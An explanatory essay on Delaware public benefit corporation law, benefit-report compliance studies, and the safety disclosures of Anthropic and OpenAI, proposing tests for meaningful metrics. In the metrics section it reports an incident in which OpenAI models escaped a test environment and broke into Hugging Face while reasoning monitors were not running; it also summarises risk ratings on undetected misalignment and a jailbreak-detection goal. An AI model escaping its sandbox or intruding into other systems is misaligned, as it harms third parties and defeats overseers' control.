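# Metrics and reporting requirements that would make public benefit corporation status meaningful for AI companies

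## What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, and whose directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. It pays tax like any other company and, unlike a nonprofit, can distribute profits to its owners. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created the form in 2013. It remained uncommon for the next decade, and Jens Dammann of the University of Texas counted 19 PBCs with publicly traded shares in December 2023, according to an explainer in the Cyprus Mail.

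AI companies have since made the form matter more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been a PBC since 2021, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, turned its business into one in October 2025. Both present the status as a sign that they will not simply chase profit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it changes anything, because a PBC and an ordinary company can make the same release decisions for the same reasons, and Delaware law requires very little reporting that would reveal a difference. Better disclosure about safety testing, board decisions and effects on people might reveal one. How much better it would have to be depends on what the law already requires.

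### The stated benefit

The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, eight brief sections of the state's corporation law. Section 362 loosely defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on any category of people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect may be artistic, religious, medical, technological or of another kind. A company must name at least one "specific" benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state, and identify itself there as a PBC.

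Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, states its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's "long-term benefit". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through copies of the company's Delaware certificates, found that the 2021 version promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

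A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's PBC. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the purpose in the nonprofit's charter: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do.) The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring, commits the PBC to the same mission and locates it in Article III of the PBC's charter.

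Neither sentence is specific enough to check. A board could release a powerful model early because humanity gains from having it sooner, or hold it back because humanity gains from caution, and cite the same clause for either decision. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged OpenAI to define "safe" and "benefits all of humanity" in the PBC's charter, arguing that a publicly filed charter would make the commitments durable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reworded the mission statement in its nonprofit tax filings six times in nine years, and that the last rewording removed every reference to safety. Those filings are separate from the charter, but they show how easily a mission can change when only the organisation has to approve the wording.

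The legislature has also made the status easier to give up. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, the original 2013 act, required approval from 90% of each class of a company's stock to become a PBC and two-thirds of each class to drop its stated benefit. Amendments in 2020 abolished both supermajorities. The main restrictions on changing a benefit clause are now those a company has adopted itself or accepted from a regulator. OpenAI has accepted such restrictions from a regulator. Its PBC can't amend Article III without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of mission.

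### The balancing duty

The central obligation is in Section 365(a), which requires the board to balance three things when it runs the company: the stockholders' financial interests, what is best for the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank or weight the three, or set a minimum for any of them, so a board could describe itself as balancing whether it gave the public benefit 5% or 95% of its attention.

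The rest of the section mostly protects directors. Under section 365(b), a director owes no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the people a PBC exists to help have no claim against its board. The same subsection deems a director's duties satisfied if the decision was informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if even one sensible person could have approved the decision.

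Section 365(c) softens the duty further. Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can still count as disinterested when weighing safety against revenue. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to meet the balancing requirement is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally under the rules on directors' personal liability and on the company paying their legal costs. In 2013 a company had to write that protection into its charter, but it is now the default.

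OpenAI operates under a stricter rule than the statute on safety and security issues. According to the California Attorney General's agreement, the PBC's charter requires its board to consider only the mission on these issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. The directors are therefore not supposed to balance competing interests when deciding them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, pressed for the same thing; her office's account in Delaware News (2025) lists among her aims that the PBC's financial interests should not dilute the safety mission. The rule's scope is unclear, which makes violations difficult to detect. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue.

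### The benefit report

Section 366 is the only part of the subchapter that makes a PBC account for its public benefit. At least once every two years the company must give its stockholders a statement, commonly known as a benefit report, on how it has promoted the benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must contain:

1. the objectives the board has set for promoting the benefit and those interests;
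2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

The third item on this list comes close to requiring metrics, and a company that took all four seriously would produce something useful. But the board controls every stage. It chooses the objectives and how to measure them, management gathers the facts, and the company assesses its own success.

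Suppose an AI company's board adopts the objective "advance the science of AI safety" and the standard "number of safety papers published". The company reports 40 papers over two years and concludes that it did well. The report has all four elements, but readers can't learn from it whether the company tested its models before using them or whether anyone got hurt. Section 366 would also let the board switch standards in the next report if the number of papers fell.

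Section 366(c) then lists three things that a company's charter or bylaws "may" require, and that a company can therefore leave out:

- a report more often than every two years;
- publication of the report, as opposed to delivery to stockholders alone;
- a third-party standard (a yardstick for social performance written by an independent body), a periodic certification by a third party, or both.

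By default, a Delaware PBC can assess its own performance, report only every two years and keep the report private. The subchapter does not require it to file the report with any public office and sets no penalty for a late, thin or missing one. Some other states' benefit corporation laws demand more. OpenAI has again accepted more than the minimum by agreeing with California that its PBC will publish a fully public report on its mission at least once a year. Unlike Delaware law, which requires four items, the agreement does not specify the report's contents, so OpenAI decides what counts as "progress toward its mission". Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's governance arrangements leave it wide leeway in how to measure whether it benefits society (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

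### Who can sue, and for what

Only stockholders can sue under the subchapter to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 excludes most of them. Plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% of its outstanding shares or shares with a market value of $2 million.

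Those two tests differ greatly for large companies. Two percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $20 billion, which only the largest investors could put into one stock. Once the company lists its shares, $2 million is enough, which is one ten-thousandth as much.

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, when its shares, priced at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), began trading on the Nasdaq. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) put its valuation at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, meeting the 2% test would have required a $30 billion stake, equal to more than a third of all the stock sold in the offering. Meeting the $2 million test would have required 24,097 shares at the offering price, or 17,938 at the opening price of $111.50 that Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Since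 plaintiffs can pool their holdings, 180 people with 100 shares each could have met the $2 million test at the opening price.

OpenAI's shares are not yet listed, so the 2% test still applies. The company filed confidential papers for a stock offering in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that stake is still the 26% that Fortune reported in February, 2% of OpenAI is worth roughly $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft, which held 27%, easily meet the test, but a worried employee with a few million dollars in stock does not.

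The threshold also applies to more kinds of lawsuits than it did in 2013, when section 367 covered only derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf. The current text covers "any action" to enforce the balancing duty, whether individual, derivative or of another type. Derivative plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions, including section 327's requirement that they owned stock at the time of the alleged misconduct. Someone who first buys Anthropic shares after a scandal therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over it.

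Section 367 restricts actions to enforce "the balancing requirement of § 365(a)", so its wording does not cover a company's failure to send the benefit report, which section 366 requires. A stockholder with a single share therefore would not seem to need to meet the 2% ownership threshold to ask a court to order a missing report. However, the subchapter contains no procedure or remedy for a breach of section 366, so the stockholder would have to rely on general corporate law, with an uncertain result. A successful suit would likely produce a report whose contents the board still controls. The company does not owe the report to people who own no stock.

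Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor then at Tulane, said of the public benefit corporation (PBC) form in the Cyprus Mail, "It doesn't actually have any real enforcement power behind it." That is a little less true of Anthropic since its listing, because thousands of investors can now meet the ownership test for suing. Public authorities can sometimes sue under other laws too. In July 2026, a Delaware judge gave the first real indication of how PBC stockholders fare in court.

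### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

MPower Financing, the company in the case, is a Delaware PBC that helps international students pay for their education. According to the law firm Cooley, which gives the fuller account of the case, MPower tried to raise money from investors in late 2024 and failed. Its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. Two of its existing lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money in exchange for the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. If the lenders converted, their holding would rise to about 85%.

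MPower's board set up a special committee of three independent directors. The committee hired advisers, looked for a deal with less harsh terms, opened the company's records to other potential investors, and finally approved the lenders' offer. Other stockholders sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not searched hard enough for alternatives.

Since the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon* decision of 1986, directors who sell control of an ordinary company have had to seek the best price reasonably available, and judges examine how they went about it. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that Elon Musk offered so much money for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

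Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that *Revlon* does not bind the directors of a PBC, because a duty to get the best price can't coexist with a duty to balance price against two other interests. He left open whether courts might apply a modified test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", under which a judge would ask whether the board's balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He didn't need to decide that question because section 365(b) was enough to dismiss the suit. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested, and they complained only about money, never alleging that the committee had failed to inform itself about students or the company's public benefit. Cooley reads the ruling as requiring a plaintiff to plead that the board failed to inform itself on all three interests.

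So a PBC board is free to turn down money for the sake of its mission, as supporters of the form always wanted. The same ruling suggests that courts will review a board's balancing only lightly. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that section 365(b) works as a statutory business judgment rule. On that reading, a judge will not second-guess an informed and disinterested decision unless it amounts to waste, so a board can use its freedom to protect the public or to ignore it.

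One trial-court ruling, made before anyone had gathered evidence, supports only limited conclusions. PBC status may not have changed the result, since Cook added that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim anyway under section 144, a separate protection that ordinary corporations also have. Nobody argued that MPower had neglected its students. The kind of suit that matters for AI, in which stockholders claim that a PBC has sacrificed its public benefit to profit, would raise questions that this one did not.

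Such a suit would need facts about what the board knew and what it weighed, and stockholders mostly don't have them. Cooley notes that MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, not because the record proved that the committee had balanced. Cook twice pointed out that the plaintiffs had not first used section 220, which lets stockholders demand a company's internal records. Weak reporting therefore keeps information from the public and also deprives the few people entitled to sue of the facts they would need.

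### What would count as a useful metric

The legal text is good evidence of directors' duties but no evidence of how they act. Sections 362 to 367 don't show how often, if ever, Anthropic's directors discuss the long-term benefit of humanity. Evidence of conduct has to come from measurement, and two kinds of measurement are available.

A process metric records what a company did, such as the share of its models that it tested before its own staff began using them. An outcome metric records what happened to people or systems, such as injuries or intrusions. Both could apply to a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The share of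 evaluations that ran under monitoring is a process metric, and the number of outside companies that the models broke into is an outcome metric. Process metrics are available early and the company controls them, but it can score well on them and still do harm. Outcome metrics measure what people care about, but serious harms are rare and slow to appear, and it can be hard to tell who caused them.

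For either kind, five tests separate a metric that would tell outsiders something from one that fills a page:

1. It has a fixed definition, so that this year's figure and last year's count the same thing.
2. It can show failure. Some possible value would be bad news, and readers know in advance which.
3. An outsider can check it against evidence that the company did not simply compose for the purpose.
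4. It is hard to game, meaning that the cheapest way to improve the number is to improve the thing it measures.
5. It has a consequence attached, such as a delayed release, a fine, or a claim that somebody is entitled to bring.

The imaginary company's count of 40 safety papers is fairly well defined, and anybody can check it. But any number above zero looks like progress, researchers can split one paper into three, and nothing happens if the total drops. The share of models tested before internal use is a more promising metric, since 60% would plainly be a failure for a company that had promised 100%. It still needs a definition of "tested" that the company can't quietly relax, and somebody with enough access to confirm that the list of models is complete.

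It is especially important that a PBC's metrics can show failure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Figures on how many people use a chatbot, or how many hours it saves them, may describe real benefits, but an ordinary for-profit company would produce those benefits too. The informative figures cover occasions when protecting safety or the public interest would have cost the company money, and show whether the company did so anyway.

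## How benefit corporations have reported in practice

Delaware lets a PBC keep its benefit report private, but most other states with benefit corporations require them to publish it, so anyone can check whether they do. Murray checked in July 2014 for *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015). He started with the 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, New York, Virginia and Hawaii, and dropped 23 that had dissolved, merged or gone inactive, which left 100. He searched every page of the websites of the 76 companies that had them and tried to contact the other 24. He sent all his messages within a week because he worried that managers in the small social enterprise community would hear about the survey and rush out a report.

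He had expected 30% to 60% of the companies to have one. Eight did, five in California and three in New York.

Of the 24 companies without a website, 22 never replied and two admitted that they had not written a report. Excluding the 22 would raise the rate only to about 10%, and Murray counted them because the law requires a company without a website to give its report to anyone who asks. His survey covers young, mostly small firms in four states at one point in time. Some of them may have sent a report to stockholders without posting it, although that would also have broken the rules.

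Later searches also found few reports. Cetindamar (2018), in *Designed by law*, checked the websites of 151 companies that had become benefit corporations between 2010 and 2012 and found reports on 15 (10%). Another 19 companies sent a report after an email request. Either those reports already existed but weren't public, or the companies wrote them in response to the email, as Murray had worried they would. Cetindamar puts the combined 34 at 27% of the companies able to report. That looks a little low, since the study's table shows only 106 of the 151 as still active, and 34 out of 106 is 32%.

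These two studies are not fully independent, because 87 of Cetindamar's 151 companies came from Murray's four states and both samples cover the same early years. *Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019) examined 1,530 companies identified by the state of Minnesota and by B Lab, the nonprofit that led the campaign for benefit corporation laws. Most had published no report, and many had no website.

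### What the law asked of them

On paper, the law required detailed reporting from these companies. Most states based their reporting rules on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template for state legislatures. Under this model act, Murray explains, a company must publish a report on its website, free to read, within 120 days of the end of each financial year. The company must describe how far it created a public benefit and anything that hindered it. It must also assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard, and disclose any connection with the organisation that wrote the standard. If it switches standards, or applies the same one differently from the year before, it must explain why.

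That is far more than Delaware requires, and a B Lab official told Murray that Delaware's reporting rules were weaker than B Lab would like. Two of the model act's clauses would help a metric meet the tests for usefulness. One would prevent an AI company that measured its public benefit by counting safety papers from switching to a different standard without disclosing it when the count fell. The other, on hindrances, calls for companies to report at least some bad news.

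The model act states that nobody needs to audit or certify the report, and it sets no specific penalty for a company that never writes one. None of the four states Murray studied had such a penalty or required companies to file the report with a public office. A stockholder could go to court over a missing report, but a customer could not, even with the company's written admission that it had none.

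Demanding rules with almost no enforcement produced a compliance rate of 8%. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for Delaware, because the reports can be private and no public list exists of the companies required to produce them. In *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records in 13 jurisdictions, but could not find a comprehensive list for Delaware, which it expects is one of the main hubs.

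Murray had other explanations for the low reporting rate besides weak enforcement. The benefit corporation form was new, many lawyers had not heard of it, and most of the companies had little money or staff. One manager told him that her company had no report because it was "in pilot mode without revenue yet", apparently unaware that the law made no exception for that. Larger firms in the sample, such as the clothing company Patagonia, did report.

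A company worth a trillion dollars does not have these excuses. Anthropic and OpenAI have lawyers to remind them to report and reputations to protect, so the 8% figure is a poor predictor of whether they will publish anything. The content of the early reports is a better guide to what might go wrong.

### What the reports contained

The eight reports that Murray found ranged from two to 50 pages. Patagonia's had 43. Nella Terra Cellars, a Californian company, produced a two-page report that named "John Franco" as its third-party standard. Murray points out that no court has decided whether one little-known individual can serve as a standard.

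Cetindamar graded the 34 reports in the later study by length and detail. Half were five pages or shorter. About a quarter of the companies offered only general statements, while 14%, or roughly five companies, described their activities in detail and included rich data on their social performance. The rest fell in between. Of the 151 companies, 68 had left the public benefit statement in their founding documents empty, so readers had no stated benefit to compare with any report from those companies.

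These grades measure how much companies wrote and whether they covered the required items. Neither study checked the reports' claims against what the companies had done, so a long, detailed report could have scored well even if its claims were false.

Murray blames the law for some of the vagueness, because it requires narrative descriptions rather than numbers. He proposes that each company, or preferably the organisation behind its third-party standard, choose a few quantities and commit to them for perhaps five years. If the standard-setter chose them, readers could compare all the companies that use the same standard. He doubts that legislators could pick the numbers themselves, because benefit corporations work in too many industries for the same measures to suit them all. This objection is much weaker for AI developers, because there are few at the frontier, and they build similar products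 and test for many of the same dangers.

### B Lab's certificate

People often confuse benefit corporations with B Corps, and Murray found a business law textbook that did so. A benefit corporation is a legal form created by state law. A Certified B Corporation, or B Corp, is a company that B Lab has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards, and it may or may not also be a benefit corporation. Murray says certification costs from $500 to more than $50,000 a year, depending on revenue, but the underlying standard was free to use, so a company could measure itself by that standard without having B Lab check the result.

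Most companies that reported used this standard (seven of Murray's eight and 23 of Cetindamar's 34), which makes comparison easier. However, Cetindamar warns that certified companies tended to reuse their B Lab submission as their benefit report, and that the version on B Lab's website was an index value with little detail. Such a score does not show whether the company delivered the benefit promised in its charter. An AI company might score well overall for how it treats its staff and saves energy, even if nobody asked whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities.

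Among the annual benefit reports filed in Minnesota from 2016 to 2022, those from companies certified by B Lab were the most extensive, followed by those from uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab, and then the rest. David Lucas, a management professor at Syracuse University, found this by using text-analysis software on all the reports. He concluded that private certification plays a profound role in getting companies to comply with reporting rules. *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (Connor, 2023) describes the study. Connor runs a centre that promotes industry self-regulation, so the finding supports his position.

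Companies choose whether to seek certification, which makes its effect on reporting hard to isolate. A firm whose founders care a great deal about its social purpose is more likely both to pay for a certificate and to write a long report, and it might have written the same report without B Lab. Wilburn and Wilburn's results fit this explanation. The companies with excellent reports either held B Lab's certificate or had focused on social responsibility before they became benefit corporations. The second group, at least, may well have been in the habit of reporting before they took on the legal status.

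### Enforcement in Minnesota and abroad

Connor calls Minnesota the only state that effectively enforces reporting. Its law, which Murray quotes, requires the secretary of state to revoke a company's benefit status if its annual report is more than 90 days late. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025) lists the companies that filed, including Quality Bicycle Products and Lovejoy's Bloody Mary Mix, and links to each report. Each report covers the company's benefit mission, its activities in the previous year, the barriers it faced and the progress it made.

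Any compliance rate for Minnesota would be too high, because companies that don't file lose their status and are no longer counted. Murray also thinks revocation is a flawed punishment, because a company that regrets becoming a benefit corporation could stop filing and lose the status without the supermajority vote that leaving normally requires. He prefers fines, followed eventually by dissolution. New Hampshire's law already provides for dissolution, and Florida lets courts award legal costs to stockholders who sue over a missing report.

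Britain has a dedicated regulator for its community interest companies, a form designed for social enterprises. Murray cites figures showing nearly 100% reporting compliance among more than 10,000 of them, under a part-time regulator with a staff of six and a budget below £300,000, or less than £30 per company. Community interest companies are also mostly small, so lack of resources can't fully explain why 92 of Murray's 100 companies had no report. However, the British figure counts reports received and doesn't measure how much they contain.

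A French *société à mission* (a company with a mission) must state social and environmental objectives, set up a mission committee to monitor them, and have an independent verifier examine its progress. The verifier compares the company's conduct with its own stated objectives, which neither a B Lab score nor Minnesota's filing deadline does. A company that falls short can lose the status. An Italian *società benefit* must publish an impact report every year, which is closer to the American model act. The American counts cover neither country, so they provide no evidence on how well these rules work.

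### Companies with listed shares

Publicly traded PBCs are a closer comparison for Anthropic than wineries and bakeries. They include the insurer Lemonade, the glasses retailer Warby Parker and Veeva, which sells software to drug companies. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting* observes that many mature PBCs include their benefit reports in public sustainability or impact reports. These often follow general frameworks, such as the Global Reporting Initiative's standards for reporting environmental and social effects.

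This gives readers longer reports and some recognised measures, but it doesn't ensure that they learn about failures. A Delaware board writes its own objectives, and Delaware law treats vague and specific ones alike, even though a vague objective is almost impossible to fail to meet. A company that promises to "expand access to eye care" can count one free pair of glasses as progress. If it promises a million pairs by a certain date and delivers 700,000, readers can see the shortfall.

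*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann 2024) gives the best picture of how seriously listed PBCs bind themselves, although it examines charters and other signals of commitment and does not grade benefit reports. Dammann collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever been publicly traded, excluding those that went public by merging with a shell company, and compared them with the charters of similar ordinary corporations. Some PBCs had several provisions to reinforce their social commitments, some had none, and most were in between. Use of B Lab's certification also varied.

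PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to adopt the stronger provisions. Dammann infers from this that weak charters may reflect inexperienced lawyers, and advises regulators to hold back while practice develops. But companies that already wanted strong commitments may instead have sought out lawyers who knew how to write them. Under either explanation, a company that can hire any law firm it likes can't reasonably blame a weak charter on inexperience.

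### xAI's thirteen months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted benefit status and later dropped it. A filing record from the Nevada Secretary of State (2023) shows that it was formed on 9 March 2023 as an ordinary corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI amended its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, and gave as its purpose a "material positive impact on society and the environment" overall. The model act defines a general public benefit in the same words, which don't mention AI and would suit a company in another industry equally well.

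In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit corporation status. That November it sued OpenAI and described itself to the court as a "Nevada benefit corporation". It was still claiming the status in court in May 2025, when the change had not yet become public.

Nevada law required xAI to report while it was a benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* said that an outsider would have to assess the company's compliance every year and that xAI would have to publish a report on its public impact. The article probably overstated the first requirement, because the model act, whose reporting rules most states largely followed, lets a company assess itself against a third party's standard. Murray lists Nevada among the states that did not require companies to file their reports with a public office. He also found that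 Nevada was the only state whose law expressly allowed a lawsuit over a missing report, but mainly stockholders and directors have an automatic right to bring one.

The Future of Life Institute's account cites Nevada's reporting duty but no report from xAI. xAI may have owed at most one report before it gave up benefit corporation status in May 2024. On the model act's timetable, a company whose financial year ended in December 2023 would have owed its first report by 29 April 2024.

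The xAI case shows how little outsiders could see. In Nevada, a company could drop its benefit corporation status and keep claiming it in court for months before the public found out, whereas in Minnesota anyone could have noticed that a company had disappeared from the annual list of reports. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show why xAI dropped the status or whether the status influenced anything the company did.

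### Cause or association

The firmest conclusion from these counts is that good rules about what a report must contain were not enough to make companies write one. California and New York had annual deadlines, mandatory publication and third-party standards, yet nearly all of their early benefit corporations failed to publish a report.

Researchers found reports where a public office collected them and could act against companies that didn't file. The comparison is rough because Minnesota and Britain differ from Murray's four states in the period covered, the companies involved and much else. A much better test would count reports in one state before and after it introduced a penalty and compare them with reports in a similar state, but none of these studies did that. It is still easy to believe that enforcement increases filing, because a Minnesota company that doesn't file loses its benefit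 corporation status.

The evidence on report quality is weaker. Certified companies write fuller reports, but they are also the companies most likely to have wanted to, so certification may not be the reason. Fuller reports are also not necessarily useful. Murray cites two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that mandatory disclosure rarely works because it requires lawmakers, companies and readers all to do demanding jobs well. They point out that disclosures are often too complex for their readers and already too numerous. None of the counts measured whether benefit reports changed what companies or readers did.

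The rule with the best evidence behind it is a penalty for not filing, but large, closely watched AI companies are unlikely to skip their reports. They are more likely to file long, uninformative reports on time, and Minnesota's penalty applies only to companies that don't file.

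## What AI companies' own benefit reports and filings disclose

Anthropic published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) with a foreword in which its president, Daniela Amodei, promises a new one every year. This is more than Delaware law requires. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so it already owed stockholders at least two benefit reports before 2026, but the law allowed it to keep those private.

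Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and that the report sets out both how Anthropic defines success and the proof that it is getting there. That is a fair standard to hold it to. The document is short, with an appendix that starts on page 19, and most of it assesses progress on five "pillars". The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* gives each pillar a title and a one-sentence goal:

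1. "The technical problems of AI safety are solved": it is possible to develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
2. "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law": developers everywhere work safely, and regulators enforce it.
3. "AI strengthens democracy and global stability": democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
4. "AI expands prosperity and human flourishing": unprecedented growth lets every person pursue a good life.
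5. "AI's benefits are shared by everyone": benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities that AI creates.

The page gives no measures or dates for these goals. They are still an improvement on the charter, because a reader can at least argue about whether democracies lead in AI, while "the long-term benefit of humanity" is too vague to argue about easily.

### Goals that depend on other people

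All five goals describe the state of the world, while Section 366 concerns the narrower matter of the company's own success in meeting its objectives. Amodei acknowledges this difference in her foreword, writing that Anthropic directly controls outcomes in some areas and depends on partners and governments in others.

This makes it hard to assign credit or blame. The second pillar will advance if Congress passes a strong AI safety law next year, whether or not Anthropic's lobbying made any difference. If no law passes, Anthropic can fairly say that it doesn't control what Congress does. To judge Anthropic, readers need to know what it did, such as which bills it supported and what changes it asked for.

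Several of the goals also suit the company commercially. An American AI developer that helps democracies "hold the lead" also helps itself stay ahead of its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) acknowledges that most of the company's mission work happens internally and that activities such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits have "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. A PBC is supposed to pursue both, but activities that serve both can't show what the board does when it has to choose between them.

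### The numbers in the foreword

The foreword contains many figures. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

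These claims name specific places and organisations, so a journalist could check some of them by calling the people involved. The Ebola example also has a baseline, but it compares the new time with the slow end of the old range, so the typical saving may be smaller than it looks. It also measures hours of office work rather than the course of the outbreak.

None of these figures comes with a target, so readers can't tell whether finding 20,000 security flaws in a year would have been a disappointing result. Any number above zero sounds good, as it did for the hypothetical company that counted its safety papers. The number of flaws patched would also be more useful than the number found, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it.

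The least favorable of these figures comes from clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso, which show that over 6,000 women visited for prenatal care but health workers attended the deliveries of only 1,762. That is less than 30%, although some of the women may not have given birth yet. The team is trying to address the discrepancy, so this could become the best metric in the foreword if Anthropic gave the new percentage in next year's report. On its own, the percentage describes a health system but doesn't show whether Claude improved it.

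### Pillar 1 and the four elements of section 366

The figures matter most for safety, and the first pillar is a good test of how the company's goals would work as a benefit report under section 366.

Anthropic's stated objective is for the technical problems of AI safety to be "solved", so that powerful AI "can be developed and deployed" without severe, irreversible harm. This aim is clear enough, but it would be hard to show that the company had fallen short of it. The objective sets no date, so the company could describe every year before success as progress. It also requires only that safe development be possible. If another developer's model caused a disaster, Anthropic could still maintain that this condition was met and point to its own models as proof.

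Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, sets much more precise objectives. One of them, preserved in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The company already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks through a "bug bounty" programme. In February 2026 it undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would match or beat the combined findings of the programme's hundreds of participants. It said it would judge the result by comparing the two sets of findings, and expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

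Anthropic could have missed that goal, and readers knew in advance what would count as missing it. Other goals on the roadmap were easier to meet. Anthropic completed one on "moonshot" research by choosing two projects and starting work on them. It completed another by writing an internal report on data retention and sending it to its leadership. Outsiders can't tell from either result whether anyone became safer.

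The stated confidence also helps readers judge whether the goals are too easy. A company that is only moderately confident of meeting each goal should miss some, so if Anthropic completed every such goal, readers could reasonably suspect that it was choosing easy ones.

Anthropic reported that it met the jailbreak goal on 6 October 2026. It had built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the update describes bounties on the biological safeguards. Readers can see this difference because the company archives old goals with their original wording. The model act similarly requires companies to explain a change of standard.

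Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents the company's argument and evidence about how much danger its current models pose. It breaks the argument into numbered claims and gives a likelihood for most of them in words. The company considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning that they consistently pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Two of the four claims supporting that judgment use the weaker rating "somewhat unlikely". The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

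Those disclosures are uncomfortable for a company to publish about its own product, and they are good evidence that the first pillar's problems remain unsolved. But Anthropic would need to say in advance which ratings would count as solving them.

Anthropic decided for itself that it had met the jailbreak goal, which section 366 allows. The company would have to state its objectives so that some plausible fact could show it had missed them before readers could judge for themselves.

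According to a news summary on Webull, a share-trading platform, Anthropic disclosed that models had been used on one occasion without the safeguards it requires against biological risks. It fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. If the board had adopted the objective "in 2026, every use of a model that requires biological safeguards will have them switched on", and measured the share of use that was covered, the lapse would bring the figure below 100% and the company would have missed its objective. Under the current goal of solving AI safety, the same lapse counts only as a setback.

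| Element of section 366 | What Anthropic has published on safety | What would let a reader find a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The technical problems of AI safety are "solved" | A date, and a definition of "solved" |
| Standard | For one roadmap goal, a comparison with the bug bounty | A threshold for each major risk, fixed before the period starts |
| Facts | Results of that comparison; a lapse in biological safeguards | Failures alongside totals, such as all the use that required safeguards |
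| Assessment | The company's own finding that it met the roadmap goal | "Met" or "missed" for every objective, with outside confirmation |

Most of the items in the right-hand column would take little effort to provide. Anthropic has already written an objective it might miss, the jailbreak goal. It could set ten such objectives under the first pillar and report on all of them each year.

### A pillar about benefits

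The result is similar for the fifth pillar, on sharing AI's benefits with everyone. It states an objective, but any company is certain to fall short of reaching "everyone", so readers learn nothing from the shortfall. They need an intermediate objective, for instance that a given number of clinics in low-income countries will be using Claude by the end of 2027 and will still be using it a year later.

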